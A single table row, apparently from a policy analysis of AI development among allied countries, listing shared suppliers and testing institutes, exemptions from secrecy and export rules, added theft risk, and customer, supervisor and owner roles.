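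| Allies | Some shared suppliers and testing institutes | Exemptions from secrecy and export rules | More places from which to steal | Customer: little. Supervisor: shared tests. Owner: chips, staff and perhaps joint control |
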